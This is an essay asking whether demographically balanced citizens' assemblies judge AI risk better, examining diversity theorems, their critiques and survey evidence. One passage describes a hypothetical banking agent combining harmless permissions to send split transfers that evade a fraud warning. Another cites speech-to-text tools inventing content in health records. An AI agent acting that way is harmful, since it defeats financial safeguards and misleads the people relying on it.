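# Does demographic inclusion bring the cognitive diversity needed to judge AI risk?

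## What does the claim say, and which kinds of diversity does it involve?

The claim is that demographic inclusion, the practice of choosing a group's members so that it contains people of each gender, age band, ethnicity and so on, improves the group's judgment. Suppose a government convenes a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary residents who study a policy question and recommend an answer. It chooses 40 members, balanced by gender, age, ethnicity and education, and asks them whether an AI company's published safety plan is adequate. The plan lists the dangers the company tests its models for and the steps it will take if a test finds one. Many people who favour such panels expect members from different walks of life to think differently, and so to judge the plan better together than 40 people of one background would.

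Real panels come close to the imagined one. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva to gather 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days of deliberation on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose them. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered for the four days. The organisers then held a lottery among the volunteers, weighted to bring the group closer to targets for age, sex, education and political self-placement. People with tertiary education made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group, which had 19 women and 21 men. The targets did not include ethnicity or anything about how a volunteer reasons.

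Calls for more such panels are common, and they tend to make several promises at once. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the UK set up a standing assembly on AI, with members who reflect the demographic makeup of the population. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to engage "diverse actors" early in the development of a technology. It says, as quoted in *Lost in Translation* (2025), that this "enriches the understanding of issues", builds trust and aligns innovation with society's needs. Only the promise of better understanding is epistemic, meaning that it concerns getting things right. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, comes closer to the epistemic claim when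 it lists "culturally plural oversight" among the ways openness can make AI safer.

People also defend inclusion because giving everyone a chance at a seat is fair, and because citizens have better reason to accept a decision when people like them took part in it. Both arguments could hold even if a mixed panel judged no better than a uniform one.

### Identity, cognition and values

Identity diversity means differences in social category among a group's members. The people who now assess AI risk professionally have rather little of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questionnaires over several rounds. About 68% were men and 26% women. Of the 211 whose region the study records, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

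Cognitive diversity means differences in how people represent a problem, search for answers and predict outcomes. Two members of the panel might approach the same safety plan differently. One might ask what a criminal could do with the model, while the other might ask which manager has the power to stop a release and what that manager would lose by using it.

Value diversity means differences in what people want or in how much risk they accept. Two members might agree that a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack, but disagree about whether to release it. One thinks the medical research it speeds up is worth that risk, and the other doesn't.

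On a real panel, these differences are hard to tell apart from the outside. A member who votes that the plan is inadequate may think the danger is greater than the others do, or may agree about its size but be less willing to accept it. The distinction matters because the argument that diversity makes groups smarter concerns cognition. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, the political theorist Landemore (2012) illustrates that argument with a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, that suffered repeated muggings on a bridge. Residents, police, a city technician and an accountant considered a parked police car, an undercover officer and electric lights before settling on three solar lamps. They all wanted the same thing, and Landemore argues that the search would have suffered if they hadn't. A panel on AI may well include one person who wants the technology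 to go away and another who wants it sooner, and their disagreement about a safety plan may contain no information about the plan.

### Perspectives and heuristics

The term "perspective", from the theory of problem solving, makes "thinking differently" more exact. A perspective is a way of representing a problem, and the social scientist Page writes in *Making the Difference* (2007) that it determines "what is next to what". Page's example is a cook whose squash soup tastes bland. The cook picks up the cumin, notices the curry powder beside it, and tries that. If the jars had been arranged by colour, the cook might have tried cinnamon instead.

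The same applies to AI. A panellist who compares AI models to medicines will think of trials before release and reports of side effects afterwards. One who compares them to new employees with keys to the building will think of supervision and who can take the keys back. Even if the two are equally clever, their different comparisons help them notice different gaps in the plan.

A heuristic is a rule for moving from one candidate answer to another, or for reaching a judgment from limited cues. Page imagines two engineers who want to speed up an assembly line. One splits each task into smaller tasks, and the other changes the order of the tasks. On the panel, one member's rule might be to ask, for each promise in the plan, who loses money if the company keeps it. Another's might be to check whether the plan would have prevented the worst AI incident of the past year.

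Landemore, who builds on this vocabulary, warns against confusing cognitive diversity with its causes, among which she names gender, ethnicity and genes, or with its symptoms, such as differences of viewpoint and opinion. She expects it to correlate with both. In her example, people guess the population of Milwaukee. Those who live in Chicago tend to guess too high and those from smaller cities too low, because each starts from the city they know. Where a person lives is the cause, the habit of starting from a familiar figure and the figure itself are the cognitive part, and the guess is the symptom.

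By that standard, organisers who balance a panel by gender or education are selecting on possible causes of cognitive difference, and the Swiss organisers, when they balanced political self-placement, were selecting on something closer to a symptom or a value. None of them selected on cognitive difference itself, though these proxies may be good enough if they correlate strongly with it. Page thinks they often do, but he also calls identity a "crude proxy" and points out that the category "African American" includes a recent immigrant from Nairobi, the grandson of a Mississippi sharecropper and the daughter of a dentist from a town in Illinois. A demographically similar group can also contain several ways of thinking, because training, as well as background, shapes perspectives and heuristics. The mostly male, mostly Western experts of the Delphi study, for example, had quite varied specialisms: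 57% counted governance failure among their fields, 47% counted AI systems' lack of capability or robustness, and 46% counted AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* treats the strength of the link between the two kinds of diversity as something to measure.

The word "balanced" adds a further complication. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a group diverse. On a representative concept, the group mirrors a reference population, so an ethnic minority that makes up 2.5% of the country gets one seat in 40. On an egalitarian concept, the group is most diverse when every category has the same share, so five ethnic categories would get eight of the 40 seats each. On a normic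 concept, a panel is more diverse the more its members differ from a group treated as the norm. If the Delphi experts are the norm, a panel of only African women would score very high.

Citizens' assemblies mostly follow the representative concept, often in a looser form that requires each group to be present without fixing its exact share. Steel and colleagues trace the appeal of that concept chiefly to democratic legitimacy. The argument from perspectives and heuristics uses a version of the egalitarian concept that also counts how much the heuristics differ. Steel and colleagues find that version in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the source of the theorem that advocates of inclusion most often cite. The usual rule for choosing members and the usual argument for a diverse membership therefore rest on different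 concepts of diversity. A single member from a small minority satisfies the rule, but it is far from obvious that one person in 40 can supply the range of perspectives and heuristics the argument needs.

### From a mixed panel to a better judgment

Put in full, the epistemic claim is a chain of four steps:

1. People from different demographic groups differ in how they think.
2. The difference bears on the question that the panel has to answer.
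3. The group lets the difference be heard.
4. The result is a better judgment than a less mixed panel would have reached.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Suppose one of the 40 is a retired nurse who remembers that staff on her ward began to ignore a monitor because most of its alarms were false. She wonders whether the company's engineers will come to treat their own warning system the same way, which is a good question that the plan does not answer. But her question comes from her job, and the organisers chose her for her age and sex; another woman of 70 might have had no such experience. Her experience would also not have helped if the government had asked only whether the company's tests can detect knowledge of chemical weapons. Page makes the same point about cars: to save fuel, it helps to think about the weight of the parts but not their colour. She might also raise the matter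 once, hear an engineer dismiss it, and not bring it up again. The Swiss organisers spent part of a morning on an exercise about inequalities in speaking time because they took that danger seriously. And a panel that does take up her point might spend a day on alarms and never notice that the plan names no condition under which the company would halt a release.

Because the claim needs all four steps, moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence in the whole. For illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%.

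Demographic inclusion may improve judgment even without the first step in the chain. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people who are unlike us prompt us to reconsider our own position. If so, a mixed panel could reason better because of how its members affect one another, even if none of them brings a distinctive way of thinking. This mechanism is different from the one in the chain, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

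### Five tasks inside "judging AI risk"

The second step depends on the question, and "Is this safety plan adequate?" contains several questions. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) adopts a common distinction between assessing a risk (estimating its likelihood and severity) and managing it. For a panel on AI, a finer division into five tasks is more useful.

One task is to explain the technical mechanisms by which a system could do harm. François and colleagues describe a banking agent, an AI system with permission to check a customer's balances, prepare payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each permission looks harmless, but together they would let the agent send three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning, avoiding the warning that a single transfer of $30,000 would have set off. A person has to know a good deal about how agents work and how engineers test them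 to say whether a company's tests would catch such combinations.

Another task is forecasting how likely a given harm is to happen, and by when. Unlike most of a panel's work, a forecast is something anyone can eventually score against the outcome.

People can also notice harms once a system is in use. Doctors have adopted speech-to-text tools to write up their consultations, and François and colleagues cite research that found invented material in the resulting health records, including racial commentary and treatments that never took place. A patient who reads the record of his own appointment can spot these errors without knowing anything about neural networks, because he has access to a place where the system fails.

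A panel also has to judge institutions, including whether a company will do what it has promised, who checks, and what happens if it does not. Much of the evidence concerns incentives and past conduct. Specialists are not always well placed to make these judgments because, as *Lost in Translation* observes, the academics and business leaders officials rely on often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI. The Swiss assembly addressed part of this task when it proposed an independent audit body to verify that AI providers and users follow good practice.

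The last task is to decide what risk is acceptable. François and colleagues describe a trade-off for AI agents that browse the web, in which giving an agent more freedom to act makes it more useful but also easier to attack. OpenAI's agent Operator, released in January 2025, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. Whether that protection is worth the inconvenience depends on what people want. A panel needs value diversity for this task, because without it the panel would misreport what the public will tolerate. But value diversity does not by itself make a panel better at working out what is true.

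Page expects identity to be closely linked to ways of thinking on matters of public policy, where life experience often shapes what people see, and less closely on scientific and technical problems. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, reaches a compatible division of labour by different reasoning. Xiyue would have assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, expert knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In emergencies, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped to set in advance. Xiyue's scheme does not cover forecasting or noticing harms in use, two tasks on which lay members might have something to add about the facts.

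## What kind of diversity do the theorems require?

People who argue that diverse groups judge better rely mostly on three mathematical results. These concern groups that search for a better answer, groups that vote between two options, and groups that average their estimates of a number. All three results depend on how the members' answers or mistakes differ, and gender, age and ethnicity do not appear in any of them.

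### A search around a ring

The best known of these results comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and a small example shows how it works. Six points lie on a ring. Each is a possible answer to a problem, and its value measures how good that answer is. In order, the values are 1, 3, 0, 6, 9 and 2, and the first point follows the sixth. A problem solver stands on one point, looks a fixed number of places ahead, and moves there if the value is higher.

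Solver A looks one place ahead. Starting from the first point, A moves from 1 to 3, sees that the next value is 0, and stops. A second solver with the same rule stops there too. Solver B checks only the point two places ahead. From the first point, that is the 0, so two Bs never move and finish with a value of 1. But if A and B take turns, A moves to the 3, B moves two places to the 6, and A moves one more place to the 9, the best point on the ring.

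The point worth 3 is a local optimum for A, meaning an answer that A's heuristic cannot improve. A's local optima are the points worth 2, 3 and 9, and B's are those worth 1, 6 and 9. A team can get stuck only where every member is stuck. For A and B, the only such point is the one worth 9, so together they reach it from any starting point.

The result depends on how far ahead A and B look, not on who they are. Two retired men from the same village will reach 9 if one looks one place ahead and the other looks two, but a young woman and an old man who both look one place ahead will stop at 3.

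Hong and Page simulated this kind of search on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. All their solvers used the same ordering of the points, so they shared a perspective and differed only in their heuristics. A heuristic was a list of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12, which gives 1,320 possible heuristics. A solver tried its three steps in order, over and over, until none of them led to a higher value.

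They ran each solver alone from all 2,000 starting points and scored it by the average value at which it stopped. Then they formed one team from the ten highest scorers and another from ten solvers drawn at random. In each team, the first member searched until it got stuck, the next continued from there, and the members kept taking turns until none could find an improvement.

In one typical run, the individual scores lay close together, from 84.3 for the worst solver to 87.3 for the best. The ten best averaged 87.1 on their own and the ten random solvers 85.6. As teams, though, the random ten reached 94.7 and the best ten only 93.2. The averages over 50 runs show the same pattern:

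| Team | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 members, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 members, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers on a given ring tend to use the same step sizes, so they get stuck in the same places. The random team's lead is smaller with 20 members because a larger team of the best solvers contains more variety.

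### What the theorem says

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver ever swaps an answer for a worse one, and it adds three conditions:

- The problem is difficult, in that no solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- The solvers are diverse, in that for any answer short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

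Suppose an organiser draws solvers at random from such a pool. By the theorem, with probability one, there is some team size and some larger number of draws for which a random team beats a team of the same number of solvers, chosen as the best from the larger draw.

Solvers A and B meet these conditions. Working alone, A averages 5.83 over the six starting points and B averages 6.17, so B is the best solver. If the organiser fills a team of fifty by tossing a coin for each seat, the team will almost certainly contain both kinds and so always reach 9. If the organiser instead draws ten thousand solvers by coin toss and keeps the fifty best, all fifty will be B's. Fifty B's do no better than one, so that team scores 6.17.

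Page restates the theorem's conditions in plainer terms. The problem must be hard, the people must all be smart and diverse, and the team must have more than a handful of members, drawn from a large pool. If the pool has only 15 people, the best ten will probably beat a random ten, because the best ten will be varied anyway. "Smart" here means having some relevant skill. Page does not expect anthropologists and economists to produce cold fusion in a physics laboratory. A citizens' panel might therefore meet this condition when judging whether a company has reason to keep a promise, but not when judging whether a test can detect dangerous knowledge in a neural network.

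None of the conditions mentions identity. Hong and Page write that their paper is only about cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity. *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), the University of Michigan's press release on the paper, likewise explains that the diversity in the study did not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age. Using the theorem to argue for a demographically mixed panel requires assuming that people from different groups search for solutions differently, which Page believes but the theorem does not show.

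The diversity condition requires that wherever the other solvers are stuck, someone can make progress. Even a real difference in thinking may not meet it, because, as Hong and Page point out, two solvers with different perspectives and different heuristics can make exactly the same moves. Suppose a safety plan omits what would make the company halt a release, and none of the 40 panellists would think to look for that. Adding a 41st member from an age group or region missing from the panel helps only if that person would look for it.

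### Diversity, randomness or coverage?

Thompson, a mathematician and the theorem's most prominent critic, began *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) by showing that the theorem is false as originally stated because it overlooks ties. Her counterexample has four answers worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver can jump from the worst answer to the best but is stuck at both of the 2s. The other two solvers can only move from one 2 to the other. At either 2, somebody can therefore move, as the formal condition requires, but nobody can reach a better answer. The theorem holds if no two answers have the same value. Page replied in 2015, and Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), regard this part of the critique as easy to work around. Page's 2007 version of the diversity condition had already required an improvement rather than just a move.

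Thompson's second objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. The random team wins because it is large enough to include a copy of everyone in the pool, while the other team consists of many copies of one solver. A real employer can't hire more people than apply. Romaniega (2023) takes this objection further in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* by proving a version without copies or probability. If everyone together can always improve on a wrong answer, and the best solver alone sometimes can't, it follows almost immediately that everyone together beats the best solver. Romaniega adds that a large enough random team always contains the best solver and always finds the best answer, which is a reason to doubt that the assumptions describe any real group. The assumptions also imply that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would solve no more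 problems than one.

These objections seem right about the theorem itself. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, are more sympathetic to the idea and accept the proof, but they call the result a relatively weak claim that certain numbers exist. An organiser with 40 seats can't use it to work out how much skill to trade for how much variety.

Thompson argues that the random team in the simulation did well because it was random, rather than because it was diverse. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. To test her objection, she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

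The original measure of diversity is flawed because it compares two heuristics position by position, so it counts the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose members together covered as many of the available step sizes as possible, and those teams did significantly better than random ones. They also cite a 2019 paper by Singer, a member of the group, which shows that diverse groups clearly beat random groups on some measures of diversity. So Thompson was right that the original measure does not explain the result, but randomness does not explain it either. Teams do better in the simulation when they have more coverage, meaning a wider range of different moves that their members can make between them.

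Random teams in the original simulation were very diverse. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that nearly half of them had all 12 step sizes and only 13% lacked more than two, so most teams could try nearly every possible move. No panel of 40 people could come close to knowing every useful way to examine a safety plan, so the simulation gives little evidence of how a panel with partial coverage would do.

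### When skill beats variety

On a ring of random values, a solver's success in one place does not predict its success elsewhere. Grim and colleagues first confirmed the original result: with teams of nine, the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they also found that the step sizes that did best on one ring were no more likely than others to do well on the next. The "best" solvers were therefore the luckiest, whereas an expert can be expected to do well on new questions of the same kind. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise using the model to argue for democracy over rule by experts.

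Grim and colleagues then made the rings smoother. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring answers were about equally good. Solvers who did well on one such ring also tended to do well on another, so it made more sense to call them experts. Once the randomly set points were more than about four places apart on average, teams of the best solvers beat random teams, but only by a little. At an average distance of six, they scored 0.760 against 0.756.

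Other changes restored the advantage of variety. At an average distance of eight, raising the maximum step length from 12 to 24 meant that random teams beat the best solvers instead of losing to them. Larger teams also favoured variety, as did having all members search from the same point at once and then continue from the best answer anyone had found. In many respects, teams that mixed top performers with random solvers did better than teams of either kind alone.

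Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar pattern when they added a staircase of rising values to the ring, which a solver with the right step sizes could climb. Teams chosen for skill did better than random teams when teams were small and climbing the staircase took few different step sizes. Random teams did slightly better when teams were large and the climb took many.

How far these results apply depends on what judging a safety plan is like. Someone who has reviewed ten plans will probably notice more in the eleventh than a newcomer would, at least about the tests. To that extent the problem is smooth, and a panel will do worse if its members are chosen without regard to skill. If the plans also have gaps of many unrelated kinds, and the panel is large, variety should matter more. Nobody has measured which description fits better. Grim and colleagues warn against basing policy on any of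 these models, including their own. They say the original result does not show that having more women in science would bring more discoveries, nor do their results on smoother rings show that it would bring fewer.

### Yes-or-no questions

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2015) shows that the Hong-Page theorem cannot apply when there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Solvers never accept a worse answer, so any solver who starts at the right answer stays there. The difficulty condition requires every solver to fail from at least one starting answer, so every solver must get stuck at the wrong one. But the diversity condition requires that at least one solver can leave the wrong answer, so the two conditions can't both hold.

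So if the government asks the 40 panellists whether a company's safety plan is adequate, yes or no, the theorem gives no reason to want a diverse panel. If it asks how to improve the plan, many answers are possible and the theorem might apply. Diversity could still help with a yes-or-no question in some other way. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated agents who had to choose the better of two options using a set of cues, and found that diversity mattered more under some conditions and ability under others.

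The classic result about voting between two options is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Grim, Singer and colleagues state its core in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, an earlier version of their paper. If people are on average more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is more likely to be right than a single such person. If each member is 60% likely to be right, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of 41 about 90% of the time.

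Those figures assume independence, which means that, given the true answer, one member's mistake makes no other member's mistake more or less likely. If all 41 members instead take their view from the same briefing, which is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, no more often than a single member.

Demographic mixing makes people's mistakes more independent only if people from different groups draw on different information or tend to go wrong in different ways. If the 41 come from every age group and region but all rely on that briefing, they will all be wrong when it is wrong. Two sisters who have read different documents and questioned different engineers may well make unrelated mistakes. Citizens' assemblies also reduce independence by design, since members hear the same speakers and then spend days talking to one another. The jury theorem's arithmetic no longer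 describes the result, though the loss of independence may be worth it if each member becomes more accurate.

The same is true of software, which has no demographics. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* analyses teams of programs that play the board game Go by voting on moves. A team made up of copies of a single program is bound to make a significant number of mistakes, because the copies share the same biases. If the programs have different biases, the team approaches perfect play as it grows.

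### Averaging estimates

For forecasts and other numerical estimates, the relevant result is the diversity prediction theorem. It states that

crowd error = average individual error − prediction diversity.

Crowd error is the squared distance between the group's mean estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the truth. Prediction diversity is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's mean.

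Suppose the truth is 10 and three people estimate 6, 12 and 15. Their mean is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The squared distances of the estimates from their mean are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. The crowd's squared error equals the first average minus the second (15 − 14 = 1).

The equation holds for any set of numbers. Each person's distance from the truth is their distance from the group's mean plus the mean's distance from the truth. When we square this sum and average it over the group, the cross terms cancel because the distances above the mean balance those below it. Page illustrates the equation with seven experts who predicted the order of the top dozen picks in the 2005 NFL draft. Their average error was 137.3 and their prediction diversity was 102.9, so the crowd's error was 34.4, lower than the best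 expert's 75. A crowd does not always beat its best member, but its error is never larger than its members' average error.

Page concludes from the equation that diversity matters as much as individual accuracy. Romaniega objects that the two play asymmetric roles. The example shows why if the third person estimates 30 instead of 15. Prediction diversity then rises from 14 to 104, but the average individual error rises more, from 15 to 140, so the crowd error goes from 1 to 36. If all of a group's members are accurate, its crowd error must be small, but wide disagreement gives no such guarantee because some members may be badly wrong. Diversity helps when it comes without a matching loss of accuracy.

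Here too, diversity depends on people's estimates, not their demographic labels. Two women who estimate 6 and 15 add plenty of diversity, while a man and a woman who both estimate 12 add none between them. For demographic mixing to help, the two groups' averages have to lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is called bracketing. Suppose the truth is 10, the women on a panel average 8 and the men average 12. A panel with equal numbers of each then averages exactly 10. If the women instead average 12 and the men 14, the mixed panel averages 13, and a panel of women alone would have done better.

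### Why differences in values do not count

In the Hong-Page model, all solvers agree on how good each answer is, and they recognise an improvement when they find one. Romaniega lists this shared scale as the theorem's first assumption. Value diversity violates that assumption, because people with different values can disagree about which answer is better.

The small ring shows what can happen then. Suppose A and B agree about every point except the second, which A rates at 3 and B rates at 0, and they move only when both see an improvement. They start at the first point, which both rate at 1. A proposes the second point, but B refuses because B rates it lower. B looks two places ahead and finds a 0. So they stay at the first point, although both rate the fifth at 9. The same heuristics always found the best answer before. Skill would now help more than variety, because a solver who looked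 four places ahead would go straight from the first point to the fifth, and neither A nor B would object.

On a real panel, the second point might be a proposal that outside auditors inspect every model before release. One member thinks the delay is worthwhile and another doesn't, so the proposal fails. An amendment that would have satisfied both, such as auditing only models that fail an early test, may then never come up. The panel could take a provisional vote and carry on, but its final decision might depend on which proposals it happened to vote on first.

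The theorem predicts that a diverse team will reach a higher value, but if members disagree about which answer is best, and not only about the steps towards it, there is no single scale for measuring that value. Including people who are more averse to risk may make a panel's verdict more cautious, and that may serve the public better, but the theorem gives no reason to call the verdict more accurate. Balancing an assembly by political self-placement, as the Swiss organisers did, makes sense for deciding what risk is acceptable, but it probably also brings in more of the disagreement about values that the theorem assumes is absent.

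## Do people of different backgrounds think differently enough to matter?

Demographic mixing can bring the benefits the theorems describe only if people from different groups tend to search for solutions differently or make different mistakes. Page expects them to, because people reason by analogy and draw the analogies from their experiences. A panellist who once worked in a slaughterhouse may compare an AI company's safety plan to what the managers there did in the week before an inspection. Gender, ethnicity, age and class all affect people's experiences, so they should also affect which analogies come to mind.

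In *Office Hours*, an interview in the university magazine *Michigan Alumnus*, Page adds that identity influences people's interests and goals. He concludes that a team without identity diversity "can be only so cognitively diverse". He imagines an intelligence analyst with top grades from an elite university who underrates a Turkish immigrant with weaker grades, even though the immigrant speaks the language, knows Turkey's culture and has lived as an outsider.

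Much of what the immigrant offers is knowledge rather than a way of thinking. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Page's book *The Diversity Bonus* counts both, including information and knowledge in a person's "cognitive repertoire" along with heuristics and mental models. *Reconciling epistemic and identity diversity* (Stein, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Groningen, also links identity to both knowledge and ways of thinking, since people of the same gender, age or sexual identity often share experiences. The thesis opens with the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which the man who feels a leg takes the animal for a tree and the man who feels the tail takes it for a snake. The men need not think differently, since their reports would change if they swapped places.

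The difference between knowledge and ways of thinking matters for a panel because knowledge is easier to share. If one member knows that a company quietly dropped a promise, she can tell the other 39 in a minute. It is harder for her to pass on her habit of asking what a promise would cost the company. But somebody has to have the knowledge first, and the organisers who write the briefing may not know that it exists.

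Page expects the link between people's backgrounds and how they think to vary with the task. He told the political scientist Farrell in an interview that identity diversity can improve results where the link exists. The strength of the link therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

### Standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers and sociologists have a more specific argument for a link, called standpoint theory. It holds that people's position in society affects what they can know, and that people with little power sometimes understand things that more powerful people miss. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because members of a dominant group find it hard to notice assumptions they all share. In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins had given the example of Black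 women who worked as servants in white American households. They saw these families up close without belonging to them, and they had to understand their employers far better than their employers had to understand them.

The leading defenders of standpoint theory deny that belonging to a group is enough to give a person insight, so the theory does not by itself justify quotas. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie denies that the members of a social category all share some essential way of seeing, or that oppressed people automatically know better. She and Harding hold that a person achieves a standpoint by thinking critically about how power has shaped her situation and what she takes for granted, often together with others in the same position. A woman does not bring a feminist standpoint to a panel merely by being a woman. Harding also thought that men could learn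 to start their thinking from women's lives.

Suppose one of the 40 panellists is paid by the task to label training data for AI companies. She may know that what supervisors ask for on a busy day differs from a company's published rules for checking dangerous material. She may also have worked out why by talking with other labellers. Standpoint theory gives a good reason to want her on the panel, but the organisers' targets for age, sex and education would not distinguish her from thousands of other women of the same age and schooling.

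The theory is most plausible for questions about institutions, where some people live with the results of decisions that others make. It gives little reason to expect better answers to technical questions. Its defenders argue mostly from cases. They often cite the women who entered primatology in the 1960s and 1970s and drew attention to the behaviour of female primates, which earlier fieldworkers had largely neglected. Such cases make it credible that newcomers can correct a shared blind spot, but they don't show how often newcomers do.

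### How much of the variation lies between groups?

The main objection to inferring how people think from their identity is that people within a group differ so much from one another.

Suppose the men and women on a panel estimate some quantity. Within each sex, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, which measures how widely they spread around that group's average. The two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the groups are equal in size, each group's average lies d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is d²/4. The variance within groups is 1. The between-group share, meaning the fraction of all variation that lies between the groups, is therefore

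(d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

Group membership explains 1% of the variation between people when the difference between group averages is small, 6% when it is medium and 14% when it is large. To explain 50%, the averages would have to be two standard deviations apart, which is close to the gap between men's and women's heights.

If two groups' estimates are normally distributed and their averages differ by a small amount (0.2 standard deviations), a random member of the higher group gives a higher estimate than a random member of the lower group only 56% of the time. The expected squared distance between two people's estimates, in units of the within-group variance, is 2 if they belong to the same group and 2.04 if they don't. With a difference this small between men and women, replacing one of two women with a man adds almost no expected disagreement.

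Averaging can still make a small difference between groups useful, because a larger crowd reduces the noise in individual estimates but not a bias that all its members share. The expected squared error of a crowd's average is the square of its bias plus the remaining noise. For eight people whose estimates vary independently, that noise is 1/8, or 0.125. If *d* is 0.2 and the truth lies midway between the two groups' averages, each group has a bias of 0.1. A crowd of eight from one group then has an error of 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.135. In a crowd of four men and four women, the biases cancel, which leaves 0.125. Adding a ninth person to the single-group crowd would reduce the error more than mixing does, to 0.121.

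The table gives the same calculation for larger differences and for a panel of 40, always with the truth midway between the groups:

| Difference (*d*) | Between-group share | 8 people, one group | 8 people, mixed | 40 people, one group | 40 people, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.285 | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.025 |

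Mixing groups reduces squared error by d²/4 whatever the crowd's size, but that is a larger share of the error in a large crowd. With a small difference between groups, mixing removes 7% of the squared error in a crowd of eight and 29% in a crowd of 40. Experiments with small crowds could therefore understate what inclusion does for a citizens' assembly. However, the figure for 40 people assumes their errors are independent, which is unlikely in an assembly because members hear the same speakers and talk to each other.

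All these figures also assume bracketing. If both groups instead estimate too high, one by 0.5 and the other by 0.7, the difference between them is still 0.2, but a mixed crowd of eight has a bias of 0.6 and an error of 0.36 + 0.125 = 0.485. Eight people from the better group would have an error of 0.375. Even with bracketing, a mixed crowd can do worse than the better group alone. If one group is 0.1 too low and the other 0.9 too high, the mixed crowd is 0.4 too high. With equal numbers from each group, the mixed crowd is more accurate only if the worse group's bias is less than three times the better group's.

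But an organiser rarely knows which group is better. In the example where both groups estimate too high, eight people from the worse group would have an error of 0.615, so choosing a group by coin toss gives an expected error of 0.495. The mixed crowd's error is slightly lower, at 0.485. Mixing is therefore a reasonable hedge even without bracketing, because it avoids the worst case, but it hardly improves on the average of the two groups. Even this small advantage comes from squaring the errors, which gives large mistakes more weight.

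### What happened in real estimates

De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, used simulations to work out when a small mixed crowd can beat a uniform one. They arrived at three necessary conditions:

- Social identity must predict people's judgments.
- Its effect must be at least moderate in size.
- The groups' average estimates must bracket the truth.

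De Oliveira and Nisbett then ran seven surveys to see how often real judgments meet these conditions. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes the nine tasks participants completed. They predicted, for example, how many points rival football teams would score in a game and how many votes presidential candidates would win. They also judged opinions on political statements and ratings of two dozen books. The researchers formed crowds of eight by drawing participants at random from either one social group or several, then averaged each crowd's estimates.

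The judgments rarely met all three conditions. Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate than uniform ones, but typically by a very small margin, and the two were nearly equal on numerical judgments. Both kinds of crowd could still be more accurate than individuals. A person who averages a few estimates from similar friends therefore gets most of the available benefit.

Identity had a good chance of mattering in several of the tasks. Supporters of a team have a reason to expect it to score, and conservatives and liberals read different news about candidates. If loyalties like these seldom divide people's estimates enough to help a crowd, a panel's organisers can't assume that age or sex will do so on an unfamiliar subject. De Oliveira concludes in the university's release that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike", and that people who expect social groups to differ on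 such judgments may be stereotyping. This criticism applies to some well-meant arguments for inclusion, because an organiser who invites an older woman to hear how older women think is assuming that they think alike.

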